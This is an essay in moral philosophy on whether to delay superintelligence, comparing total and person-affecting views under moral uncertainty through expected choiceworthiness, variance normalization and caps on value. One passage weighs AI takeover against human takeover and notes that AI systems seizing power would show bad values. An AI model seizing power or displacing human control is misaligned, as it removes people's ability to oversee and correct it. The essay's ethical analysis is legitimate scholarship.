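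David Denkenberger made this objection under Barnett's essay, saying that the two futures would have to match to within one part in a billion. In the running case, a match within 0.6 percent is enough. But for a future of $10^{24}$ lives, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the match must be closer than one part in a trillion.

The average $a$ covers everything that might follow a catastrophe, including cases where neither humans nor AI survive. Toby Tremlett pointed out that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems can look after themselves. If everyone died, the power plants would stop, and the AI would stop running too. Barnett considers the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth, AI included, extremely unlikely over the next several decades. But even if AI successors were worth exactly as much as humans, delay would still be better if more than about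 one in 160 of the catastrophes it averted would have left neither humans nor AI.

Vasco Grilo, another commenter, puts the danger too low even for that. He guesses that humanity has a one in 10 million chance of going extinct in the next ten years. If a year's delay removed all of that risk, it would save 700 million future life-years in the running case, while existing people would lose about 87 billion, so a convinced totalist should launch too. But if the future holds $10^{18}$ lives, the totalist should wait.

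### What the successors would be like

Many people doubt that AI systems would be conscious. If they aren't, and only experience matters, then a galaxy full of them would be worth nothing. Bostrom calls this "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this objection is confused because it assumes, without justification, that biological material has a special property that sophisticated computers will lack.

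If the official is 70 percent confident that the successors would be conscious, the futures with conscious successors would have to be worth, on average, 1.42 times as much as a human-run future for $a$ to reach 0.994. Barnett thinks something like this is possible, because AI minds might produce more well-being from each unit of energy and might choose an enormous population where humans would prefer a small and rich one.

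But doubts about machine consciousness also affect the human-run future. Barnett expects most of the joys and relationships of the future to be among digital people, and Newberry's largest estimates also assume digital minds. If both futures are digital, a doubt that applies equally to both cancels out of $a$. Such a doubt supports delay only to the extent that humans would keep more of the future biological or take more care to create minds that can feel.

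Dylan Richardson worries that future minds could be much stranger than ours. AI systems might have only brief episodes of experience that begin and end with particular tasks, or one enormous mind might take the place of a society. Such beings might never build a civilization, let alone a happy one. Richardson puts the chance of merely episodic minds at 50 percent, which he admits is a random guess.

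The successors' goals also matter, especially if a mind designed to flourish can hold far more well-being than one that runs a factory. One critic of Barnett imagines a million possible value systems, of which humans hold a thousand, including the critic's own. The critic's values get a thousandth of the influence if humans stay in control, but only an expected millionth if an AI draws its values at random from the million. A totalist who assumes that value follows influence should then set $a$ at about a thousandth.

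Barnett answers that AI systems' values aren't random, because the systems learn from human writing, and that creating happy minds is a simple enough goal for other intelligent beings to adopt. He adds that few humans are utilitarians. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting the figure of a thousandth, but they don't bring the average up to 1. If an official gives equal weight to the critic's figure and to exact equality, $a$ is about 0.5, and delay leads by about 1.7 trillion life-years. The average can return to 1 only if the official also gives some weight to futures that are better than the human-run one.

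Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests that current AI systems live up to human moral standards better than humans do, but this may not be true of the AI systems that would seize power. The relevant comparison is between those systems and the humans who would seize power, and seizing power is evidence of bad values in either case. Preventing an AI takeover also would not necessarily leave a decent and representative human government in charge.

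### Keeping the choice open

Another reply to Barnett is that the official doesn't have to know $a$, because humans can't reverse a takeover. If they remain in control and later discover that AI systems would make better use of the future, they can still hand over control.

Suppose the official thinks an AI-run future is equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much as a human-run one. Then $a$ is 1, and launching is the better choice in the table. But if the AI-run future is better, humans who stay in control might find this out and hand over control, with probability $u$. The future under human control is then worth $1 + 0.5u$ on average, and delay wins once $u$ is above about 1.2 percent. If humans might also hand over control when the AI-run future is worth nothing, delay wins only when $u$ exceeds their probability of doing so in that case by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

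Barnett objects that this gives a privileged role to human judgment. The option is valuable only if the people who hold it would use it well, and he expects them to spend most of their resources on themselves. He may be right, but the argument requires only that they have a slight tendency to choose well. Someone can also be enthusiastic about AI rule and still favor patience. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) supports handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reconsider their values in light of moral argument, but only once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. A totalist who agrees has a reason to want time for the testing.

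### Whether the difference would last

Barnett replied to Denkenberger by discussing $h$ in the formula. Preventing a takeover today may only postpone it. Delay would then add some years of human control, a brief period by astronomical standards, but leave the long-run future much the same.

Denkenberger replied that he too thinks an eventual loss of control is likely, but that the stakes would still be astronomical even if it were 99.9999999 percent certain. Whether they would be depends on how large the future is. In the running case with $a$ at 0, the official should launch if the chance of a lasting difference is below about 0.6 percent. Being 99 percent sure that humans will lose control anyway is therefore not enough to justify launching, but being 99.9 percent sure is. At Denkenberger's one in a billion, the future would have to hold about $6 \times 10^{20}$ lives before delay became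 the better choice.

The difference could also fade gradually. Suppose 10 billion people are alive at any time, and the effect of delay on whether their lives happen halves every $H$ years. The expected gain is then about $0.005 \times 10^{10} \times H/\ln 2$ life-years. Weighted by 10 percent credence in the total view, this gain equals existing people's loss when $H$ is roughly 3,000 years. For a convinced totalist, the two are equal when $H$ is roughly 300 years. Grilo suspects that the effects of policies become unpredictable after a certain amount of change rather than a certain number of years, so fast growth after the launch could make the forecasts fail much sooner.

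Barnett compares AI with housing regulation and war because few policies have effects that anyone can trace for 3,000 years. A catastrophe that left the world empty would be different, because nobody would remain to undo its effects. Whether the comparison holds therefore depends heavily on whether a catastrophe would leave successors.

### Letting the clearer benefit decide

In the discussion under *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety*, Barnett gives substantial weight both to people now alive and to an impartial utilitarian view. The case for speed seems to him strong for people now alive, while the utilitarian case for delay seems weak and very uncertain. He therefore favors speed, because the case for it is clearer.

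Under expected choiceworthiness with a common life-year unit, Barnett's conclusion doesn't follow from weak evidence alone. The probabilities that determine $F$ already include the uncertainty, and $F$ can be heavily discounted and still exceed 21 billion life-years. Suppose the official gives a 51 percent chance to an AI-run future being worthless and a 49 percent chance to its being worth twice as much as a human-run one. That lowers $a$ only to 0.98, but delay then gives future people 700 billion expected life-years. Even discounted to a tenth, that gain is 70 billion, more than three times what existing people lose.

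If she swaps the two probabilities, the total view also favors a launch, as existing people's interests already do. Barnett has complained that such reasoning makes policy too sensitive to small changes in the estimates and would have people constantly changing strategy based on fragile analysis. The reasoning is indeed unstable, which makes it a poor basis for a policy that takes years to carry out. But this instability is no reason for the official to follow existing people's interests instead, because an estimate of exactly 50 percent would be just as fragile.

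In a 2026 essay, Barnett says he would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. With the running case's other numbers, existing people would lose about 670 billion life-years on balance from the ten-year delay. At 10 percent credence in the total view, the official should still accept that delay unless $a$ is above about 0.9. Barnett's refusal is consistent with his belief that AI successors might be worth as much as humans, but his conclusion doesn't follow for someone with an ordinary degree of doubt about that belief.

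### What would make the total view silent

The argument would work if every reason to think that delay improves the long-run future were matched by an equally strong reason to think that delay makes it worse. $F$ would then be zero, and existing people's interests would decide. It is natural to assume such symmetry when choosing between two routes to work, either of which might change history in ways nobody can foresee. With AI, the considerations are specific and don't mirror one another. The possibility of an empty world has no obvious counterpart that is exactly as probable and exactly as good. To claim symmetry anyway, the official has to treat a great deal of evidence as uninformative, and a single new argument that moved $a$ by 1 percent could overturn her policy.

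Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, doubts that people can predict so little. An observer five million years ago who learned that humans were coming could not have predicted much about the fate of chimpanzees, but could have guessed that humans would dominate them and that their numbers would fall.

A more modest position is that the official cannot honestly give a single number for $a$. She might instead use a range of probabilities, under which $a$ could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. On the total view, the effect of delay then ranges from a gain of about 17.5 trillion life-years to a loss of the same size. A common rule for such cases counts one option as better only if it is better on every probability in the range, so the total view ranks delay as neither better nor worse than not delaying.

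Even if the total view doesn't settle whether delay is better, Barnett's conclusion doesn't yet follow. If the official combines the two views first, the combined value of delay also ranges from positive to negative, so she may choose either option. Launching is mandatory only if she evaluates delay on each view separately and ignores any view that doesn't settle the question. Small shifts in the range can then reverse her decision. The total view favors delay on every probability and determines the decision if the range ends at 0.99, but she ignores that view entirely if the range ends at 1.01.

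The person-affecting view may not give the official a clear answer either. If her range for the cut in risk runs from 0.1 to 1 percentage point, it includes the 0.7 points at which existing people neither gain nor lose from delay. They could lose 67 billion life-years or gain about 35 billion. The medical benefits they would get from AI are uncertain too. Guthmann writes, "You can't claim cluelessness on the harms and then assume the benefits are guaranteed," and notes that a new drug needs at least seven years to get approval even if AI could invent it instantly.

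Evaluating policies one at a time can also forfeit a sure gain. Imagine two safety measures that each take a billion life-years from existing people. Their uncertain long-run effects are huge but cancel exactly, and together the measures are certain to add a trillion future life-years. The total view gives no verdict on either measure alone, so an official who relies only on views that give one rejects both. Together, the measures would take 2 billion life-years from existing people, but the future gain would still count for 100 billion after she multiplies it by her 10 percent credence in the total view.

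The remaining possibility is a rule that ignores very small expected differences. This differs from ignoring tiny probabilities, because the difference can be small even when both outcomes are quite likely, as with 51 and 49 percent. If the official disregarded any change of less than 0.01 points in the chance of a good future, she would launch in the 0.99 row of the table, where delay raises that chance by only 0.005 points.

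Small differences add up under this rule. Suppose a catastrophe would leave nothing of value, and a year's delay cuts the risk by half a point, or about 0.0014 points a day. Under the rule, she ignores the long-run benefit of waiting one more day, so every morning she should launch. But if she compares launching now with waiting the full year, the benefit of waiting is far above the cutoff, so she should wait. Her choice would depend on whether someone described the policy in days or in years.

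She also couldn't apply the rule to everyone. A 0.01-percentage-point change in extinction risk amounts to about 810,000 expected deaths among people now alive, which no official could dismiss as too small to count. If she ignores such changes only when they affect people who don't exist yet, she does so because she gives future people less weight, not because the changes are small.

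## Rules that give each view an equal say

In the running case, the total view determines the decision because the official counts life-years in the same unit on both views, and future people have far more life-years. She could instead rescale the views so that each one's influence depends only on her credence in it. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a way to do this and compared it to an election, in which every vote counts once no matter how strongly the voter feels.

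Under Lockhart's range rule, the best available option on each view gets the same score, say 10, and the worst gets 0. Options in between keep their relative positions. The official then multiplies each score by her credence in the view and adds up the results for each option, as she would with ordinary expected choiceworthiness.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance normalization, which takes account of every option and not just the best and the worst. For each view, the official works out the average value of the options and subtracts it from the value of each one. She then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread around their average. (The variance is the standard deviation squared, so equalizing one equalizes the other.) Finally, she weights the results by credence and adds them up:

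$$S(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} C(T_i) \times \frac{CW_i(A) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average of the values that view $T_i$ assigns to the options, and $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation. If a view assigns every option the same value, $\sigma_i$ is zero and she can't divide by it, but such a view doesn't affect the choice anyway.

### Two options, then three

When there are only two options, the average lies halfway between them, so each option is one standard deviation away from it. In the running case, launching now scores +1 and delay scores −1 on the person-affecting view, where the options differ by 21 billion life-years. On the total view the scores are reversed but no larger, even though the difference is 35 trillion life-years. With a credence of 0.9 in the person-affecting view and 0.1 in the total view, launching gets 0.8 and delay gets −0.8. The range rule also favors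 launching. With two views and two options, both rules follow the view with more credence, as My Favorite Theory does.

The stakes can become very lopsided without changing this. Suppose a year's delay cut the risk by 0.688 percentage points. The delay would take about four and a half days of expected life from each existing person and give future people 48 trillion life-years, but the official should still launch. If the delay cut the risk by 0.689 points, existing people would gain about half a day each, both views would favor delay, and she should wait.

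A third option makes the rules more responsive. Suppose the official can launch now, delay briefly or delay for a long time. These options are worth 10, 8 and 0 on the person-affecting view and 0, 6 and 10 on the total view. The averages are 6 and 5.33, and the standard deviations are 4.32 and 4.11. The table gives each option's normalized values, and its combined score if the official has 55 percent credence in the person-affecting view.

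| | Person-affecting view | Total view | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | +0.93 | −1.30 | −0.07 |
| Short delay | +0.46 | +0.16 | +0.33 |
| Long delay | −1.39 | +1.14 | −0.25 |

The short delay wins. Without the long delay as an option, launching now would beat the short delay 0.10 to −0.10, because the person-affecting view has more credence. Adding the long delay changes which of the other two options wins, even though the long delay itself comes last in the table. With only two options, the difference between them spans the whole scale on both views. With the long delay included, choosing the short delay over launching now loses only 2 of the 10 points on the person-affecting view and gains 6 of the 10 on the total view.

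Multiplying all the total view's values by a trillion does not change the table. The average and the standard deviation also grow a trillionfold, so the division cancels the increase. The official's choice still depends on how the total view ranks the three options and on the relative gaps between them, but no longer on how many life-years those gaps represent.

In this example, launching now wins only if credence in the person-affecting view is above about 76 percent, compared with 75 percent under the range rule. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that Lockhart's rule is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalize the gap between the best option and the average. That would put the threshold at 72 percent, and equalizing the gap between the average and the worst option would put it at 77 percent. The choice of rule makes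 little difference here, but it can matter much more when most options cluster near one end of the scale.

### Why variance

Two views can be mirror images of each other, with most options fairly good and a few terrible on the first, and most fairly bad and a few wonderful on the second. If the official equalizes the gap between the best option and the average, she scales up the first view's values and scales down the second's, which gives the first more influence for no good reason. Variance normalization avoids this by treating the two views alike.

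The range rule also treats mirror images alike, but MacAskill and colleagues show that it can let a view with a tiny credence determine the choice. They apply it across all possible choices to an absolute ban on lying and a version of utilitarianism that sets upper and lower limits on value, with the lower limit at 10 billion lives of agony. On the absolutist view, nearly every act is either permissible or about as wrong as an act can be. The rule therefore gives a lie on that view as much weight as 10 billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one. It forbids someone with a credence of one in 100 million in the absolutist view to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. Equalizing variance instead of range shrinks the absolutist view's scale, because so many of its values lie at the extremes.

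Their first general argument for variance starts from a view on which all options are equally good. Such a view never affects a choice, so one can measure another view's influence by how far its values are from indifference. In the three-option example, the person-affecting view's values can be plotted as the point (10, 8, 0). The nearest point of indifference is (6, 6, 6), and the distance between them is $\sqrt{4^2 + 2^2 + 6^2}$, or about 7.5. For the total view, the distance is about 7.1. This distance is always the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of options, so giving the views equal influence in this sense means giving them the same standard deviation.

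The argument depends on straight-line distance being the right measure. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) show in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that other measures support other rules. If distance is the largest gap along any single coordinate, the same argument supports Lockhart's range rule. They prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but admit that the choice may be a matter of mathematical taste.

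The second argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one more vote would decide an election if nothing is known about how the others will vote. For a moral view, a tiny increase in credence is the equivalent of one more vote. The chance that this increase changes the choice from one option to another is proportional to the difference in their value on that view, and so is the benefit of the change by the view's own standard. The expected benefit therefore grows with the square of the difference, and averaging the squared differences over pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance.

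If one counts only the chance of tipping the choice, and not how much the change matters, the argument supports equalizing the average absolute difference instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it more natural to count both. They tentatively favor equalizing variance because it is the only rule that both of their arguments can support. A collaborator on the project was less satisfied, writing in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work had in a certain sense failed, because it found no clearly best rule.

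### Whether the two views need such a rule

MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization only for views that cannot otherwise be compared. They think the total view and presentism can be compared, so on their account the official should use common-ground scaling instead of normalizing.

She has more reason to normalize if she shares Broome's doubts about such comparisons, or if her person-affecting view is about what people owe to particular individuals. If there is then no fact about which view has more at stake, she still needs a way to choose, and it makes sense to use one that favors neither.

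Equal influence is much less plausible as an account of how views really compare. MacAskill and colleagues point out that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so it isn't unfair for a theory on which little is at stake to have little influence. They also imagine a man, Meursault, who gradually stops believing that anything matters: first art, then his duties to others, and finally his own happiness. It seems natural to say that he believes in less and less value. But if equal variance correctly described how his successive views compare, losing his belief in art would mean that everything else mattered more than he had thought. The amount at stake would stay the same until he lost his last belief, and then drop to nothing.

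Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that one might normalize two views even if they have a true common scale, so that a view with enormous stakes doesn't control every decision. An official who normalizes for this reason can accept that a future life-year is worth as much as a present one on the total view, without letting the number of future life-years determine how much influence that view has.

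### Who writes the list of options

Adding an option can reverse the decision in the running case, as it did in the three-option example with invented values. Suppose the official also considers a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would remove the 10 percent risk and leave humanity with a future of the same size. Existing people would have 40 years left on average instead of an expected 1,260, a total loss of about 9.9 trillion life-years, while future people would gain about 700 trillion.

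For existing people, the one-year delay loses about 0.2 percent of the distance between the best and worst options, while on the total view it gains about 5 percent. Weighted by the official's credences of 0.9 and 0.1, these become a loss of 0.19 percent and a gain of 0.5 percent, so the range rule now favors the delay over an immediate launch. Variance normalization does too. The ban scores far below both the delay and the launch. With the ban among the options, delay beats launching if her credence in the total view is above about 4 percent, whereas without the ban it would have to be above 50 percent.

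Anyone who can add a proposal that has no chance of winning to the agenda can therefore change the outcome. MacAskill and colleagues respond to a related worry, that voting rules of this kind encourage people to misreport their preferences, by pointing out that moral theories can't lie. But the people who list the policies can still choose which ones to include.

Variance normalization is also sensitive to how finely someone divides the options. In the three-option example, an official with 75 percent credence in the person-affecting view should choose the short delay. But if she lists a Monday launch and a Tuesday launch as separate options with the same values, she should launch. To prevent this, MacAskill and colleagues give each option a size, called a measure, and weight the option by it when computing the average and the variance. The Monday and Tuesday launches then share the size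 of the original option, so dividing it has no effect. This doesn't prevent the reversal that the ban causes, because a ban really is a different option.

With three or more views, normalizing within each decision can make the official's choices cyclic. Suppose she has 0.4 credence in a view that ranks the long delay first, the short delay second and launching last. She has 0.3 in a view that ranks launching first, then the long delay, then the short one, and 0.3 in a view that ranks the short delay first, then launching, then the long delay. When only two options are available, normalizing makes the difference between them the same size on every view, so the option with more credence behind it wins. The short delay beats launching by 0.7 to 0.3, and the long delay beats the short one by the same margin, but launching beats the long delay by 0.6 to 0.4. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use an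 example with this structure to show that every statistical normalization restricted to the available options can produce such a cycle.

MacAskill and colleagues still tentatively prefer to normalize within each decision, mainly because people can do this in practice. They see the dependence on other options as a drawback, but doubt that cyclic choices across different decisions expose anyone to a sure loss. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, two of whom (MacAskill and Ord) also co-wrote the book, would instead set the scale once for all the decisions a person might face, partly to avoid cycles and partly because some decisions seem to matter more on one view than on another.

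### Setting the scale over every possible choice

If the scale covers all possible options, adding a ban to one list no longer changes the scale. But the official then needs a measure that sets how much each option contributes to the average and the variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the credences the decision-maker would have, before receiving any evidence, about which choices she will face. If she used her current credences instead, the scale would change whenever she learned something about her future choices.

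Her prior credences may simply be a fact about her psychology, in which case another official with the same moral credences could have a different scale. It is also very hard to know where a year's delay in AI falls among all the choices she could have faced. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not offering a procedure for making it. Even if that is a good philosophical answer, it doesn't give the official a number to use.

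The total view can still dominate on this version, because a decision about extinction may be unusually large compared with the other decisions that set its scale. Suppose every possible decision has two options, and one decision in $N$ concerns extinction. In ordinary decisions the stakes are 1 on both views. In decisions about extinction they are 1 on the person-affecting view and some much larger number $S$ on the total view. If all decisions count equally, the typical stakes on the total view, measured as the square root of the average squared stakes, are

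$$\sqrt{\frac{N - 1 + S^2}{N}} \approx \frac{S}{\sqrt{N}}$$

when $S$ is very large. Dividing $S$ by this figure gives $\sqrt{N}$. After normalization, then, a decision about extinction has stakes about $\sqrt{N}$ times as large on the total view as on the person-affecting view.

The result no longer depends on the size of the future, only on how rare decisions about extinction are. If one possible decision in a million concerns extinction, the ratio is about 1,000, and a credence of just over 0.1 percent in the total view is enough for that view to prevail. If one in 25 does, the ratio is only 5, and the required credence is about 17 percent. An official with 10 percent credence in the total view should follow it if fewer than about one possible decision in 81 concerns extinction.

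The measure covers possible decisions, including choices to create or destroy whole galaxies of people, so the rarity of actual decisions about human extinction doesn't settle the matter in favor of delay. If such choices make up a tenth of the measure and have stakes at least as large as those of the pace decision, the ratio can't exceed about 3.2. The total view then needs a credence of at least 24 percent to determine the choice. If enormous choices are common enough, the variance may be infinite, in which case the official can't use it. The range rule has more trouble here, because adding happy people always makes the world better on the total view, so there is no best possible option to set the top of the scale.

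Greaves and Ord leave the outcome open for much the same reason. They find that one view can still overpower another under some normalization rules, depending on whether the rule equalizes the range or the variance, over which options, and with what measure. They consider the possibilities messy and don't work through them. They call it "an entirely open question" whether the total view would prevail in a realistic choice about extinction.

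### The price of ignoring stakes

Baker (2024) argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that normalization keeps extreme views from dominating only by making the method insensitive to stakes. He imagines someone evenly divided between Peter Singer's very demanding ethics of helping the poor and Dudeism, a religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that teaches people to take it easy. It seems clear that she should devote far more of her time and money to helping the poor than to bowling, but normalization gives both views the same influence. Sepielli's *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006) makes a similar complaint about the range rule, which treats views equally even when the decision matters more according to one than another.

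Baker goes a little too far in calling normalization "entirely insensitive" to intuitive differences in stakes. In the three-option example, the short delay wins at 55 percent credence because it loses little on one view's scale and gains a lot on the other's. When the scale is set over all possible decisions, a particular decision can also matter more on one view than on the other. But normalization does remove any difference in how much is at stake on the two views in general. It magnifies Dudeism's mild recommendations until they carry as much weight as Singer's over the whole range of choices.

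The best reply is to normalize only when views can't be compared. Baker's example is persuasive because readers do compare the two outlooks. They think neglecting the poor if Singer is right is much more serious than skipping a night of bowling if Dudeism is right. Anyone who accepts that comparison should use it in the calculation, so that the greater stakes count. If the outlooks really couldn't be compared, there would be no greater stakes for normalizing to leave out.

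This reply answers Baker's example, but it means that normalization can't protect the official from domination by a view she can compare with her own. If she accepts the life-year as a common unit, the reply gives her no reason to normalize, and the total view still determines the decision in the running case. She could normalize anyway to limit the total view's influence, but then Baker's objection applies in full. When the year's delay cuts the risk by 0.688 points, she knows that existing people lose four and a half days each and that 48 trillion life-years are at stake if the total view is true. With two options and 0.9 credence in the person-affecting view, under the rule she should launch, even if existing people stood to lose only a minute.

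## Caps on the value of a very large future

Normalization keeps the total view from dominating the official's decision, but it also makes her ignore how much is at stake. With a ceiling on value, the stakes would count up to a point, but beyond it a larger future would make almost no difference. She could put the ceiling in any of three places.

Variable-value views put it on the number of people. On the simpler of Hurka's two versions, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng also discusses under the name Theory X′, an outcome with $N$ people and average well-being $w$ is worth

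$$w \times g(N), \quad \text{for example with } g(N) = \frac{LN}{L+N}$$

Here $L$ is the limit that $g$ never exceeds. It restricts only how much value a larger population can add, so if everyone in a vast population became twice as well off, the value of the outcome would still double.

Bounded totalism puts the ceiling on the sum. One adds up everybody's well-being, as a totalist does, and then converts the total $T$ into a value that never exceeds $K$:

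$$B(T) = \frac{KT}{K+T}$$

Near the ceiling, neither more people nor better lives add much.

The ceiling can also come from outside the moral views. Baker considers a rule that leaves each view's values alone and compresses them only when the decision-maker combines the views:

$$\sum_{i} C(T_i) \times U(CW_i(A)), \quad \text{with } U(x) = M\tanh(x/M)$$

The hyperbolic tangent function, tanh, hardly changes values that are small compared with $M$ and keeps every value between $-M$ and $M$. In Baker's example, the ceiling $M$ is 100. A moderate view with credence 0.99999 assigns 10 to the first option and 5 to the second, while a fanatical view with credence 0.00001 assigns them 5 and 1,000,000. Without the ceiling, the second option has the higher expected choiceworthiness, about 15 compared with 10. With the ceiling, the first option has the higher value, 9.97 compared with about 5. An official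 who uses this rule can believe that the value of the future has no limit and still refuse to let any view contribute more than $M$.

### How low the ceiling has to be

Suppose the official caps the value of future people's lives at $K$ life-years and counts existing people's lives in full. If the future is much larger than $K$, a delay that cuts the risk of extinction by $\delta$ gains about $\delta K$ on the total view. With credence $q$ in that view, she should launch now only if $q\,\delta K$ is less than $C$, the life-years that existing people lose, so the ceiling has to satisfy

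$$K < \frac{C}{\delta\,q}$$

In the running case, $C$ is 21 billion life-years and $\delta$ is 0.005. The table shows how low the ceiling must be for launching to be the better choice.

| Credence in the total view | Ceiling on future lives only (life-years) | Time for 10 billion people to reach it | Ceiling on all lives (life-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8.4 \times 10^{12}$ | 840 years | $4.2 \times 10^{12}$ |
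| 10% | $4.2 \times 10^{13}$ | 4,200 years | $3.8 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 1% | $4.2 \times 10^{14}$ | 42,000 years | $4.2 \times 10^{14}$ |

At 50 percent credence, the case for launching needs a ceiling lower than the $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ life-years that existing people alone would live at 1,400 years each. A ceiling applied to everyone would therefore limit the value of existing people's lives too. It would also have to be even lower, as the last column shows, because the people who die during the delay would then hardly matter on the total view. A successful launch brings the world close to the ceiling with or without them. That leaves only the better chance of survival, which favors delay. For launching to be the better choice, the ceiling must be one that existing people would reach after about 520 years of life each.

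Few people would find a limit like that plausible on its own merits. If an official has only 1 percent credence in the total view, the ceiling can be as high as a seventeenth of the value of the whole future in the running case, which is easier to accept. But such an official also has less need for a ceiling.

Suppose the official, whose credence is 10 percent, caps the value of future people at 30 trillion life-years, equivalent to a population of 10 billion for 3,000 years. The break-even credence is then about 14 percent, however many people might live after those 3,000 years. Without a cap, it was one in 16 trillion for a future of $10^{24}$ lives.

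She also responds more to the stakes under the ceiling than under normalization. Under normalization, she should still launch when the delay would cut the risk by 0.688 percentage points. With the 30-trillion ceiling, the same delay gains about 20 billion life-years, weighted by her credence, while existing people lose only 100 million, so she should wait.

A ceiling imposed from outside has to be far lower, because it limits the stakes in the decision rather than the value of the whole future. If the official compares each option with launching now, the total view prevails in the running case unless $M$ is below about 190 billion life-years, or 23 years for each person alive. A ceiling that low also obscures large differences in what existing people could lose. They would lose 9.9 trillion life-years under a permanent ban on superintelligence, nearly fifteen times the 670 billion they would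 lose from a ten-year delay that cuts the risk by one point, yet the two losses are almost identical after compression.

Baker makes the same objection using two moral views on which a great deal is at stake. On the first, which has credence 0.49, option A is better by 100,000. On the second, which has credence 0.51, option B is better by 10,000. It seems clear that A should be chosen. But a ceiling of 100 reduces both differences to 100, so B is chosen because the 0.51 credence is higher. A higher ceiling would fix this example, but one could then build another with larger numbers.

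With the outside ceiling, the choice of zero point also matters, although it made no difference to ordinary expected choiceworthiness. If the official measures everything from extinction instead of from an immediate launch, both options are far above 190 billion on both views, and compression leaves almost no difference between them.

### Lives that use up the ceiling

About 100 billion people have lived so far. If $g$ levels off at 100 billion, as in the earlier example of a variable-value view, past people already account for half of the value that the number of people can contribute. The importance of humanity's survival would therefore depend on how many people lived in antiquity.

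Total and critical-level views avoid this because they are separable. Tarsney and Thomas call a view separable if it lets one ignore everybody whose life is the same in both outcomes being compared. Any view with diminishing returns to population is not separable. A supporter might accept a mild dependence on the past, since most things that become less valuable as they become more common have the same dependence. But the number of lives that a choice doesn't affect may be enormous, and then a variable-value view behaves very differently from what its supporters intended.

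Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming 100 billion were alive at any time and a tenth died each year for 66 million years. With so many lives already counted, $g$ is almost flat, and a variable-value view behaves like the average view. It therefore also converges to a critical-level view whose critical level is the average well-being of the unaffected population.

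The running case has $10^{14}$ future lives, less than a six-thousandth of the number of past mammals. If the mammals' average well-being is about zero and they count as much as people do, the ceiling has almost no effect on how future lives compare with existing ones. An official who takes an existing person's life-year as the unit then counts nearly all 35 trillion life-years in favor of delay. The view also loses some of its original appeal, because adding a very happy population to such a world would be worse than adding some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. This is close to the Repugnant Conclusion that Hurka wanted to avoid.

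Supporters can reply that mice shouldn't count as much as people. The scaled-down count of $10^{13}$ mammals is only a tenth of the future population in the running case, so the ceiling would still reduce the value of the future considerably. Life elsewhere in the universe could bring the problem back. The universe is at least 100 times larger than the part humanity could ever reach, so if life is common, at least 99 percent of that life is beyond humanity's influence.

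In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against bounded totalism from the size of the universe. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilizations, then everything humanity could do makes only a tiny difference to the total. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so in practice twice as many good human lives would be worth almost twice as much. This is true of the formula for $B(T)$, but not of every formula with a ceiling. With $K(1 - e^{-T/K})$, lives elsewhere shrink the value of existing and future human lives by the same factor, so the human future still has diminishing returns compared with the people now alive. The more sharply a curve bends, the shorter the stretch must be, and a curve with a ceiling low enough to matter in the running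 case can bend very sharply.

The official could avoid these problems by ignoring distant and past lives and counting only what her choice can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the goal of making the world as a whole better, and that it sets people who share the same values against each other. In their example, two people each want the highest average well-being among lives still ahead of them. The first must create either someone with a well-being of 0, who will die before the second person chooses, or someone at −1, who will still be alive then. The second person then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6.

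After the person at 0 has died, the second person would create the one at 6. The first person prevents this by creating the one at −1, so that adding three people at 5 raises the average more. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, but neither can bring that about alone.

A ceiling that applies only to the future creates a similar conflict between generations. People living 3,000 years from now would start with a fresh ceiling of 30 trillion life-years and think it very important that humanity continue, but the official would regard almost everything they were trying to protect as worthless.

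Another version caps the value of the difference humanity makes to the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that, on such a view, an option with worse prospects for the universe as a whole can rank higher. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. One policy adds 50 in either case, so the universe ends up worth 50 or 150. Another adds 151 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 49 if it is worth 100, so the universe ends up worth 151 or 51. The second policy is better for the universe, since it offers equal chances of 51 and 151 instead of 50 and 150. But if humanity's contribution is capped at 60, the first policy scores 50 on average and the second only 5.5, because its gain of 151 counts as 60.

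### Refusing enormous gains

A ceiling on value also affects choices that have nothing to do with existing people. Under bounded totalism with $K$ at 30 trillion life-years, the future in the running case already has 99.6 percent of the greatest possible value. On this view, the official should not let humanity's chance of survival fall from 90 percent to 89.6 percent, even to gain a future a trillion times larger and just as happy.

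Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this timidity. In their opening story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers ten times as many years in return for a 0.1 percent reduction in the probability of getting them, and keeps repeating the offer. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the probability is less than one in $10^{21}$ and the person almost certainly dies that night. A theory is timid if it refuses some trade of this kind, however large the gain, and reckless if it allows all of them, because it then gives up a sure good for a minute chance of a larger one. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

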